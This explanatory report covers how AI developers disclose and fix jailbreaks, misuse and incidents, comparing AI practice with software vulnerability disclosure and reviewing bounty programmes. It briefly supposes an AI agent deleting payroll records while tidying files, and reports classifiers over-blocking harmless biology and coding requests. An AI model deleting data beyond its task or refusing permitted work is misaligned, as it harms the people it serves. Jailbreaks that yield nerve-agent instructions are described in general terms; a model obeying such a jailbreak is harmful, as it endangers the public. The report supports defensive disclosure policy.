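# How AI developers respond when they find their models can be exploited: disclosure, postmortems and commitments

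## What developers discover, and how it differs from a software bug

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build large AI models that answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. They try to stop these models from helping with serious harm, such as making weapons or breaking into computer systems. Their measures, known as safeguards, include training a model to decline dangerous requests, limiting who has access and monitoring what customers do with it. Safeguards fail fairly often. Outside researchers find a way past them, criminals use a model without being noticed, or a company's own testers learn that a new model can do something alarming. Each time, the company has to decide whom to tell, how much to tell them and how soon, and what to change.

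Software companies have been finding exploitable flaws in their products since the 1980s and have established practices for handling them. AI developers have borrowed the vocabulary and some of the practices, but how well these fit depends on what the developer has found.

### Four kinds of discovery

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Suppose a chemistry student, testing a chatbot out of curiosity, finds a style of question that gets it to explain how to make a nerve agent. No one has been harmed, and the developer wants to close the gap before anyone is. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, but a *universal jailbreak* unlocks a wide range of harmful ones.

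*Misuse* occurs when a person uses a model to do harm, with or without a jailbreak. Suppose a developer's staff notice that one customer has spent a month generating letters in the style of a well-known bank, and that hundreds of pensioners have replied with their account numbers. Each request looked ordinary on its own. This case has victims, and most of them have never dealt with the developer.

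A developer may also find a dangerous ability in a model that works as intended. Suppose testers learn, weeks before a launch, that a new model can find unknown security holes in the software that hospitals run, and can write working attacks on them. This is a *dual-use capability* because hospitals could use it to repair their systems and extortionists could use it to break in. The defects to repair are in other people's software, not in the model.

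An *incident* is a real event in which an AI system caused harm, loss or a policy violation, whether or not an attacker was involved. For example, a company might tell an AI agent to tidy its files, and the agent might delete the payroll records, leaving staff unpaid. If a backup had restored the records in time, the event would have been a *near miss*. The people affected by an incident will want to know what happened and why.

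### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard, incident

Safety engineers, security specialists and AI researchers use different terms for problems with AI systems. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source form for reporting such problems, defines the main ones. A *flaw*, the broadest term, is a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone or something to violate a written or unwritten policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects of an AI system. An *incident* is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations. *Hazard* and *vulnerability* have the same definition, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, but safety engineers use *hazard*, while security professionals use *vulnerability* for threats to software.

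The student's jailbreak is both a flaw and a vulnerability, and a safety engineer could reasonably call it a hazard. The payroll deletion is an incident, and the flaw behind it is whatever made the agent prone to deleting things. The bank letters are also an incident, but it is debatable whether the model had a flaw, since it did what it was designed to do for a customer who lied.

Older definitions are narrower. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) quotes the definition used by the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, which counts a weakness only if exploiting it harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A jailbreak that yields a recipe for a weapon leaves the developer's data secret and its servers running, so it would not count under this definition. Many companies take roughly this view. *Abuse Risks are Often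 Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that reports of model extraction (copying a model by querying it) were in scope 90% of the time, and reports of jailbreaks 27%.

### How software security handles a bug

The standard practice is *coordinated disclosure*, which means first telling those who can fix a flaw, then telling the public after a fix or an agreed delay. The best-known institution for this is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. The US defence research agency DARPA had it set up in November 1988, after a self-copying program called the Morris worm spread across the early internet. The university calls it the world's first computer security incident response team.

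CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes the stages of coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). A researcher finds a hole in, say, an office router and reports it privately to the manufacturer, or to CERT/CC if the manufacturer does not answer or several manufacturers are involved. Whoever receives the report checks that the hole is real and decides how urgent it is. The manufacturer writes and tests a patch, and the researcher confirms that it works. In the meantime, everyone agrees to keep the hole secret, which is called an *embargo*. The parties then publish an advisory describing the hole and the remedy, and router owners install the patch. The aim is to keep attackers from gaining an advantage while the hole is still open.

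The embargo's end date matters as much as its secrecy. CERT/CC (2000) announced that from October of that year it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. The current version, CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, keeps the 45 days but allows a shorter wait when there is evidence that attackers are already using the vulnerability, and a longer one when the repair requires changing a technical standard. Before publication, CERT/CC may tell anyone it trusts who can help with the solution, often including vendors whose products are unaffected, as well as operators of critical infrastructure that it believes to be at risk. The deadline exists because researchers who see no responsible way to publish tend to publish anyway, to force the vendor to act.

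### Where the analogy breaks

Reports of AI flaws are often harder to check than reports of conventional bugs. Developers can usually reproduce a conventional bug on demand, whereas a model may give a dangerous answer once in fifty tries, and people expect models to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues use the example of a spam filter. A report that it missed one email is nearly worthless, and even thousands of missed emails may not change much, but a report of an easy, repeatable way around the filter is useful. A report of an AI flaw is therefore often a claim about frequency, and it needs statistics to support it. Developers also update hosted models without showing users a version number, so an outsider may be unable to reproduce a problem after the fix, or to tell whether the developer fixed anything.

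A researcher who finds a jailbreak may need to notify more than one developer. Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a flaw in one system is often present in similar ones, so a jailbreak found on one company's model may also work on its rivals' models. When software products share a flaw, it is usually because they contain the same component, and a coordinator can trace who uses it. A jailbreak may have no common component to trace, in which case the only way to find out which models are affected is to try it on each one. If the researcher publishes after only the first company has fixed its model, attackers can use the method against the others. Telling every developer beforehand avoids this, but more people then have to keep the secret, which makes a leak more likely.

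Fixes also differ. A programmer can often fix a conventional software bug by changing a few lines of code. An AI developer commonly responds to a jailbreak by retraining a *classifier*, a smaller AI system that monitors requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Lowering the classifier's threshold for blocking catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests that resemble them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company fixed a reported jailbreak of its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding.

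Safeguards against misuse also affect people who had no part in any attack. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so someone asking about a lab result could have the request diverted to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update that August cut such diversions by about 85%, but questions in fields like virology and toxicology still went to the weaker model.

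Better engineering does reduce the extra refusals that classifiers cause. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, reported that its classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested a newer system on live traffic, where it refused 0.05% of requests. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is an increase and the second is a total rate. Testers acting as attackers found roughly one high-risk vulnerability per 200,000 attempts. That is a strong result, but a determined attacker with automated tools can make a great many attempts.

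Because the rate never reaches zero, the embargo also has no natural end. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point using adversarial examples, which are images subtly altered to fool a classifier. Researchers have studied them for over a decade with little progress on a fix. The paper adds that ordinary computing also has flaws that can't be fixed. Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general patch, and the protocol that routes traffic between internet networks is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. Engineers block known attacks and add other layers of defence.

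There is disagreement about how much this matters for disclosure. Google has defended leaving jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme by arguing that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The two positions can largely be reconciled. Nobody can promise that the next technique will fail, but a developer can usually block a particular one within days or weeks, so an embargo can have a sensible end date.

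AI models differ most from one another in the last step, getting the fix to the people who need it. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer changes it once and every user has the fix immediately, whereas patches for ordinary software sit uninstalled for months. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an *open-weight model*, so its developer cannot withdraw it. The developer can publish a safer version, but the old copies still work, and people who want to exploit the flaw have the least reason to upgrade. Sinha and colleagues note that attackers also have full access to the model's internals. For such cases, they suggest longer embargoes and involving more parties, which would give hosting services and app makers time to add their own filters. These filters would protect people who use the model through those services, but would not affect private copies.

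This makes what a developer does before release more important. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this on open-weight models of proteins and reported in October 2026 that the filtering was effective and selective, but that its effects would not necessarily survive fine-tuning, which is further training by someone who has downloaded the model.

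Specialists disagree about whether existing processes can be adapted to AI security. *Position* (2024) argues for a fresh start because it considers adaptation "doomed to fail". Sinha and colleagues would extend the existing institutions, because attackers take the easiest route, whether the weak point is a model or the software around it. The second view seems closer to right for jailbreaks, since private reports, a neutral coordinator and a time limit still make sense when the fix is imperfect. These measures help much less with misuse and dangerous abilities, where the important information is about criminals or vulnerabilities in somebody else's systems.

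### Who may be owed what

Longpre and Appel propose a centre that would pass reports of flaws to data providers, model developers, hosting services, app makers, government agencies and, after a delay, the public. The list understandably leaves out victims, since a flaw is usually reported before it has harmed anyone. When a report concerns misuse or an incident, victims perhaps have the strongest claim to be told.

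| Party | Why it may need to know | Usual form |
|---|---|---|
| Users and business customers | Their data may be at risk, or their own products may share the flaw | Direct messages, notices in the product |
| Victims | They can limit their losses, and may not know that anyone has targeted them | Private warnings, sometimes through police |
| Other developers | The same jailbreak or the same criminal may turn up on their models | Coordinated disclosure, confidential sharing |
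| Governments | They can warn others, investigate and regulate | Incident reports, briefings, early access to models |
| Researchers | They need to know whether a fix works and whether testing is allowed | Replies to reports, bug bounties, safe harbor |
| The public | People decide whether to trust and how to regulate the technology | Threat intelligence reports, postmortems |

A *bug bounty* is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and a *safe harbor* is a promise not to take legal or account action against researchers who act in good faith. A *threat intelligence report* is a developer's published account of how attackers used its models and how it responded. A *postmortem*, written after a failure, is an account of what happened, why, and what will change.

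### The first norms, 2023 and 2024

Researchers applied the software custom of warning developers before publishing to chatbots before developers had much of a system for receiving reports. Piao and colleagues recount that when Nicholas Boucher and colleagues had earlier warned the makers of several commercial language systems about an attack using invisible characters, they got little response and most of the makers left the flaw unfixed. In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues told the companies concerned before publishing their discovery of jailbreaks that transferred from open models to the leading commercial chatbots. Later that year Milad Nasr and colleagues, who had got ChatGPT to reproduce parts of its training data, gave OpenAI 90 days' notice, a waiting period common in software security. In March 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published a way to copy part of a commercial model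 after warning the affected companies, and OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. In each case the researchers chose whom to tell and how long to wait.

Before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the UK government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, including how they handled reports of vulnerabilities. Anthropic responded with *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*. The company wanted a process for developers to tell one another about significant risks and their remedies, and was piloting one with other laboratories. It acknowledged that nobody yet knew the best practice, and committed to experimenting and sharing what it learned with governments and other developers. The document included no deadlines and no commitments to the users of a flawed model.

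Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, home of CERT/CC, set up an AI security response team that same November. The university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* reports that participants at a 2024 workshop were still calling for basic measures: a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that covered AI, and a way to pass reports between companies.

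## The case for disclosure and the case for silence

Suppose a developer learns that its model will help people make a nerve agent, or that a gang has been using it for fraud. The argument that the developer ought to tell someone has four premises:

1. The developer knows of a danger that others do not know about.
2. Those others could protect themselves if they knew.
3. Telling them would not help attackers more than it helps defenders.
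4. Nobody else is going to tell them.

If all four hold, a silent developer leaves people exposed to a harm it could have helped them avoid. When any one fails, the developer usually owes less detail or owes it to fewer people.

### Who knows, who can act and who else might speak

A jailbreak that a developer keeps quiet may not be a secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. When there are that many, hiding one protects very little. But the developer also knows things that no jailbreaker does, such as how many customers have tried a method and what they did with the answers. Public records are a poor substitute for this knowledge. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues pointed out in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) that the AI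 Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports of harm but did not track vulnerabilities or near misses. Ramakrishnan adds in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that society depends on a few companies to find out what the risks are, because so much of the expertise is inside them.

The people at risk may be unable to act on a warning. Users cannot patch a model that runs on somebody else's servers, and some of the weaknesses that AI exploits are ordinary human habits. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a fraud in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud worked because people treat a familiar voice as proof of identity, a habit that no software patch can fix. General warnings to be suspicious may also lead people to distrust true information.

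Someone other than the developer can usually act on a warning. A company can require its staff to confirm invoices by phone before paying them, and an app maker can add a filter. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a model that an auditor has certified as unbiased but that turns out to be biased against a group nobody examined. Members of that group can change how they use the model long before the developer has retrained it. When only the developer can act, a public warning protects nobody directly, but customers and voters need it to judge the company.

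Evidence from software suggests that a developer that leaves disclosure to others might wait a long time. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* covers research on a collection of attack tools for *zero-days*, which are vulnerabilities that the software's maker does not yet know about. The collection ran from 2002 to 2016, and more than half of the vulnerabilities were still unknown to the public. All of the tools came from one anonymous research group. The collection also predates AI models that can search for vulnerabilities on a large scale, so independent discovery is probably more common now.

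Victims of misuse are badly placed to raise the alarm. Someone whose bank login is stolen with a model's help may never learn that AI was involved, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung note in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). Outsiders who do know about a flaw may have had to sign a confidentiality agreement to take part in a bug bounty, in which case the developer can hardly rely on them to warn people.

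### When information helps attackers more

The hardest premise to establish is that disclosure will not help attackers more than defenders. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a *data hazard*, because the details are dangerous. An *idea hazard* is dangerous even without details. For example, the idea of using nuclear fission in a bomb may be enough for a reader who can work out the rest.

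Bostrom also describes an *attention hazard*, which can arise even when all the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options and does not know which are the most promising, so a prominent warning about one of them shortens the search. "It's already on the internet" is therefore an incomplete defence of publishing. Clumsy secrecy is also risky, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide something may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom lists these hazards without weighing them against the benefits of openness, so calling something an information hazard does not settle whether to publish it.

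Shevlane and Dafoe offer a way to weigh disclosure against silence. They ask whether attackers and defenders would have obtained the information anyway, and whether each group could use it. For defenders, they also ask how many extra people would work on a defence, whether an effective defence is possible, and how hard it would be to spread. Publication most helps attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the information but not to discover it. Publishing an easy-to-use tool along with the idea widens the zone to include people with little skill.

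They reject the popular excuse that a rival group will soon publish the same thing, because every group can say this about every other. They would have researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

The effects of disclosure vary widely between fields. Programmers can often patch a software vulnerability within weeks and send the patch out automatically, so publication tends to help defenders more than attackers. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was for each building to give up master keys, and locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility. Disclosure helps defenders even less in nuclear engineering, since the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone protect against a nuclear weapon.

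Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security. Their conclusion is about research papers and does not carry over directly to flaws in products. A jailbreak is easier to deal with than a cloned voice or a master key because developers can update hosted models centrally.

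### What happened when people disclosed software flaws

Measurements of how attackers respond to disclosure come from ordinary software, and most are old. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) recorded traffic to 14 *honeypots*, decoy computers with no legitimate users, so almost any traffic reaching them is suspect. They did this during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003, and matched the traffic to 328 randomly chosen vulnerabilities.

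Publishing a vulnerability raised attacks by 0.74 per computer per day, compared with vulnerabilities that stayed secret. Releasing a patch for one that was already public lowered them by 0.48. Both estimates are only about twice their standard errors, and the second depends on the method. In a regression that allowed for fixed differences between vulnerabilities, attacks rose by 0.17 per day once a patch was out, but in another model that accounted for elapsed time, patching a known vulnerability again reduced attacks. Attackers exploited only 44 of the 328 vulnerabilities during the study, so these figures all rest on few cases.

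Attackers seem to study patches to find the vulnerabilities they fix, as Arora and colleagues infer from the time to the first attack. That averaged 40 days when a vulnerability was published without a patch, and 16 days when the patch came out at the same time. For AI developers, this is one advantage of hosted models, since an attacker cannot download and dissect a change made on the developer's servers.

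In a later and much larger study, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras of the security company Symantec examined attacks that began before anyone had disclosed the vulnerability, using data from 11 million computers whose owners had agreed to share it. eWeek reported that the attacks started between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, and 312 days before on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. A few capable attackers had operated undisturbed for most of a year while the vulnerabilities were secret, and publication then brought in many less capable ones, which is broadly consistent with the Goldilocks zone.

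Attacks can begin soon after someone publishes a working method. SC Media reported that the security company Trustwave, in a six-month honeypot project across six countries, in one case saw attacks six days after example attack code appeared online. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Eric Rescorla cites work by Browne and colleagues, which found that the total number of exploits grows roughly with the square root of the time since disclosure. At that rate, half of the attacks seen in the first 100 days happen in the first 25. Because attacks are most frequent in the early days, an embargo is most useful if the fix is in place before publication.

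Disclosure may also make companies fix flaws faster. Arora and colleagues cite a 2005 study, which two of them wrote with others, that found early disclosure led vendors to release patches sooner. Rescorla doubts the broader claim that embarrassment pushes vendors to write safer software, and found no good data for it. Both can be right, because a company may quickly fix a publicized flaw without changing how it writes code.

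### Two jailbreaks, two answers

If a jailbreak gets a model to give reliable instructions for a chemical weapon, publishing the method before a fix would help attackers and almost nobody else. Some attackers could follow the instructions but couldn't work them out themselves. The only defenders who could use the method are the model's developer, any rival whose model has the same weakness, and the specialists who test them. Once developers have blocked the method, it is of little use on hosted models, but the instructions would be as dangerous in ten years as on the day the model wrote them, because people would still be vulnerable to the weapon.

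A jailbreak might also get a model to look for ordinary bugs in software. Attackers may well have other tools that find the same bugs, and many defenders can each run the same search on their own code and fix what they find. The harmful output is a list of vulnerabilities, which the software's makers need. The list should go to them privately and, once they have patched the bugs, to the public, so that users know to install the update.

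The two jailbreaks differ in whether a defence exists and how widely it can be deployed. If the second jailbreak let a beginner break into hospital equipment that is hard to update, it would need to be handled much more like the weapons jailbreak. If either worked on an open-weight model, the method would never become harmless.

| What the developer might disclose | Jailbreak that yields weapons instructions | Jailbreak that finds ordinary software bugs |
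|---|---|---|
| Its existence | Governments and affected developers at once, the public after a fix | The same, with less reason for delay |
| Its severity | The same people, in general terms for the public | The same people, with test results |
| The method | Affected developers and trusted testers only | Affected developers first, researchers and the public after a fix |
| The harmful output | The few specialists who must judge how dangerous it is | The makers of the faulty software, then the public once a patch is out |

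The table is one reasonable reading of the framework, and people could dispute several of its cells. Most real disagreements about disclosure are disputes of that kind. When OpenAI announced its text-generating model GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews, and it released the model in stages. Some critics wanted immediate release. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two master's students who built and published their own version, thought the delay was too long, since researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a software vulnerability. A University of Washington team chose a middle course with Grover, a model built to generate fake news for research. The team published the code but for some months gave the larger trained model only to researchers who asked.

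The current argument over jailbreaks is similar. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are among the sharper critics of developers' secrecy, but would let confidentiality agreements cover harmful outputs and full prompts. They want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and to tell governments and other affected developers. Anthropic's bounty programme for weapons jailbreaks forbids researchers from disclosing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them. Its newer channel for cyberattack jailbreaks lets researchers publish once they and Anthropic agree on the timing.

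Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the contrast comes from outside pressure on Anthropic over cyberattacks and has little to do with the severity of the risks. Some of the contrast is defensible whatever the motive, because the prompts and outputs of a weapons jailbreak deserve tighter control. It is much harder to justify keeping the jailbreak's existence secret indefinitely after it has been fixed, or requiring a researcher to get permission before warning a rival developer whose model has the same flaw.

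### Separate channels for governments and rivals

Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, turn these distinctions into a reporting system for *frontier* models, the most capable ones. They sort information into three categories. Only governments would receive details of development and deployment, such as training methods, computing power and upcoming training runs. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive information about risks and harms, including test results, incidents, near misses and dangerous abilities. They would also receive information about safeguards and how a company manages risk. Rivals would therefore learn from an incident report what the dangerous use was, but not how the developer had built the model.

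Only developers that contribute reports would receive them. This gives companies a reason to join and stops others from benefiting without contributing. Rivals and outside experts could get reports without the developer's name attached, while governments with good enough security would get the full version. Readers can still sometimes guess the company from the tests it ran. Developers might also pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually for taking part in good faith.

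In practice, the categories overlap. Developers should share safeguards with rivals but not commercial advantages, and a technique for making a model follow instructions more reliably is both. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and do not draw an exact line between the two. They also leave the timing open. A developer might report a set number of days before launch or when a model reaches a certain level of ability, and might tell governments earlier than competitors.

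Sending reports to governments only helps if officials can act on them. The proposal calls for officials who can keep secrets, understand the technical content, have the legal power to respond and are independent enough to use it. It describes this as a capacity governments still have to build. It also suggests sending reports to different agencies by subject, so that those about hacking, for example, would go to a cybersecurity agency.

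The proposal includes no separate channel for users, victims or the general public. When a criminal has used a model against particular people, a report to a government agency may lead to a warning for them, but the proposal does not require one.

### Why developers might stay silent

Reputation is the most obvious motive for silence. Developers like to announce that their models have withstood outside testing, so confirming a universal jailbreak is awkward, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave observe. Developers also usually judge the severity of reported flaws themselves, and can call them minor. Some evidence from software supports the fear of disclosure. Arora and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Telang and Wattal, which found that firms lost market value when someone disclosed a vulnerability in their products. This shows a reason to hide flaws, but not how often AI companies act on it.

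Competition further discourages disclosure. A company that reports ten jailbreaks may look less safe than a rival that has found thirty and reported none. Developers may therefore refuse to report first, even if they would all be better off if everyone reported. Kolt and colleagues propose a rule of reciprocity and deposits to address this. Protecting trade secrets is a better reason to withhold information, but it mostly justifies withholding how a company built a model, which people defending themselves rarely need to know.

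Liability is a subtler motive. Someone harmed by a model must usually show that the developer was *negligent*, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues warned in 2024 that developers might avoid investigating or documenting risks because the records could help a plaintiff prove negligence. According to Ramakrishnan, a company that tests carefully can point to its diligence, but its files may also help to show that the model caused the injury and that the company knew of the danger. That knowledge can expose the company to *punitive damages*, which courts add to the victim's compensation in order to punish the defendant.

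One proposed remedy is *strict liability*, under which a developer pays for harm however careful it was. Because its care would no longer be at issue, the developer might have less to fear from written records. Van der Merwe and colleagues listed this as an option for certain risks. Ramakrishnan, a co-author, now thinks it would be a partial remedy at best and might make things worse. If a developer must pay whenever its model is shown to have caused harm, evidence of causation becomes even more damaging for it to hold.

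Legislatures could instead penalize silence. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages against a developer that harms someone and either fails to discover and disclose the incident or has not employed independent investigators. Van der Merwe and colleagues propose requiring companies to investigate risks and treating the resulting records as evidence of care. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability will remove the problem, and argues for regulation that makes developers investigate before anyone is hurt.

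There is only weak direct evidence that liability keeps AI developers quiet. Ramakrishnan points to lawsuits over toxic substances, where scholars have described companies deciding that testing and disclosure were not worthwhile. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI (now SpaceXAI), with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain such silences, but understaffing could also explain them. OpenAI's temporary support in 2026 for a bill limiting liability shows that the company worries about being sued, but not that it ignores reports for that reason.

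Some legal advice points towards saying less. In *Negligence & AI*, Och (2026), a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, recommends caution in how companies talk about their commitment to best practices. That advice is about promises, but a general counsel could easily extend it to admissions.

None of these motives weakens the argument for telling people who could protect themselves. The pensioner whose account number a fraudster has just obtained needs the warning just as much if the developer fears a lawsuit. The motives matter because a system that depends on developers volunteering bad news has to make doing so less damaging for them, for example with the legal protection for reports that Kolt and colleagues propose.

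### Alarm as advertising

The opposite worry is that developers disclose dangers too eagerly. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling investors and customers that the model is powerful. Bostrom's typology includes statements like this, which matter partly for what they reveal about the person making them.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 was an early test and attracted a good deal of press. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, said at first that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he accepted the dangers but argued that they were a reason for openness. The students' replication suggests that withholding GPT-2 gave limited protection against anyone with similar skills. None of this shows why OpenAI made its announcement. Its staff may have been both sincerely worried and glad of the attention.

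More recent warnings can also be both informative and promotional. Ramakrishnan quotes Anthropic's April 2026 statement that a new model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. This is important news for anyone who maintains such software, and it could also help sell the model. The case for calling such statements advertising is largely circumstantial, since it rests on who benefits, and a developer can benefit from a warning that is true.

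Developers probably have an incentive to play down jailbreaks, which make a product look bad, and to play up dangerous abilities, which make it look impressive. In both cases, outsiders can check whether independent experts have tested the claim, whether the makers of vulnerable software received details they could act on, and whether the developer accepted any disadvantage, such as a delayed launch.

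## How jailbreaks are reported, fixed and shared between developers

Suppose the chemistry student who got a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent tries the same style of question on other companies' chatbots, and it works on two of them. She wants all three developers to fix the problem before someone dangerous finds it. She would also like some credit, and she does not want to lose her accounts or end up in court. There is a decades-old routine for reporting a security flaw in an office router, but the student has to work out most of the steps herself, and her report can fail at any of them.

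### Finding a channel

To design the FLARE-AI form, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws. Some belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and others to public incident databases and security organisations such as CERT/CC. Between June and August 2025 the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including developers, universities and bug bounty platforms.

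Many AI researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, or could not tell which one applied to their flaw. Of the 12 reporting systems compared, three allow anonymous reports, nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organisations. But most of the developers' forms are for conventional security vulnerabilities, not jailbreaks, and the team found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. The forms also range from 7 to 53 fields, so someone reporting a jailbreak to several developers would have to start again for each one.

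Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel at 36% of the AI vendors they examined, although the figure was only 8% among companies that provide models. A channel may also exclude jailbreaks. The 27% acceptance rate given earlier is based on only 11 vendors whose policies mention jailbreaks, three of which accept them.

When Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave published their criticism in August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety research non-profit, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments.

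OpenAI's public programmes mostly exclude jailbreaks. In March OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems such as an attacker's text taking over a user's AI agent. It doesn't cover jailbreaks, though the company may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a definite fix. OpenAI takes reports of universal jailbreaks through a private programme. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all five of the company's biological safety questions. It took applications for two months. In July OpenAI (2026) replaced it with an ongoing programme that also covers GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward.

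Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe this as a channel for reporting jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but OpenAI's announcement mentions only biology. The student's jailbreak would probably not qualify unless it also got the model to answer the biology questions.

Anthropic's weapons bounty covers chemistry, but only accepted applicants can take part. After the US government suspended access to Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak, Anthropic also opened a channel on the bug bounty platform HackerOne for jailbreaks that get the model to help with hacking. Anyone can submit a report there, but the channel does not accept jailbreaks involving nerve agents.

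Google's vulnerability programme accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack that the company defines, and sends reports of forbidden content elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the alternatives. Users can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they get no acknowledgement. They can also report illegal content through a form, but Google warns there that it may take no action. Both options are for complaints about a particular answer and have no place to explain the method that produced it.

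Meta also excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability programme, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. SpaceXAI's bounty terms direct reports of problems with its models to a safety email address. Barton-Cooper sent his October 2025 report to that address and got no reply. The address was still in the terms when he and Gleave quoted them ten months later.

### Legal exposure

The student has probably broken the developers' rules by the time she has something to report, because their usage policies forbid trying to get harmful answers. Longpre and Appel point out that terms of service may also prohibit reverse engineering and automatic data collection. A careful tester may need to collect answers automatically to show how often a jailbreak works.

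A safe harbor is a company's promise of legal protection for people who report flaws. Piao and colleagues found such a promise in 67% of the policies that mention AI, compared with 18% of those that do not. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that these promises may not cover jailbreaks, since companies often exclude jailbreaks from the bounty programs that the promises are part of. A company that does this may therefore leave people who report jailbreaks without legal protection, perhaps without meaning to.

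Evidence of some flaws is itself illegal. For example, if an image generator produces child sexual abuse material, a researcher who keeps a copy as proof or attaches it to a report may be committing a crime. Few of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared include any guidance on this.

### Acceptance and secrecy

To join OpenAI's biology programme, a researcher submits a name, an affiliation and a summary of relevant experience. A student with no record in the field may not get in. Accepted researchers must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that a researcher who is turned down, or who refuses to sign, has no safe way to report a weapons jailbreak directly to a developer.

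The three programmes that do take jailbreaks have very different terms:

| | OpenAI's biology bounty | Anthropic's weapons bounty | Anthropic's hacking channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may submit | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Payment | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | A cash reward | None |
| Secrecy | Covers prompts, answers, findings and communications | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix | No confidentiality agreement; publication once both sides agree on timing |
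| Warning another developer | No clear permission | No clear permission | Expressly allowed |

Critics see the two stricter agreements as a step backwards from ordinary software security, where a researcher typically stays silent for a few months and then publishes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when payment is uncertain. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 programme, users of the technology forum Hacker News also objected that people who signed would have no recourse if the company rejected their submission.

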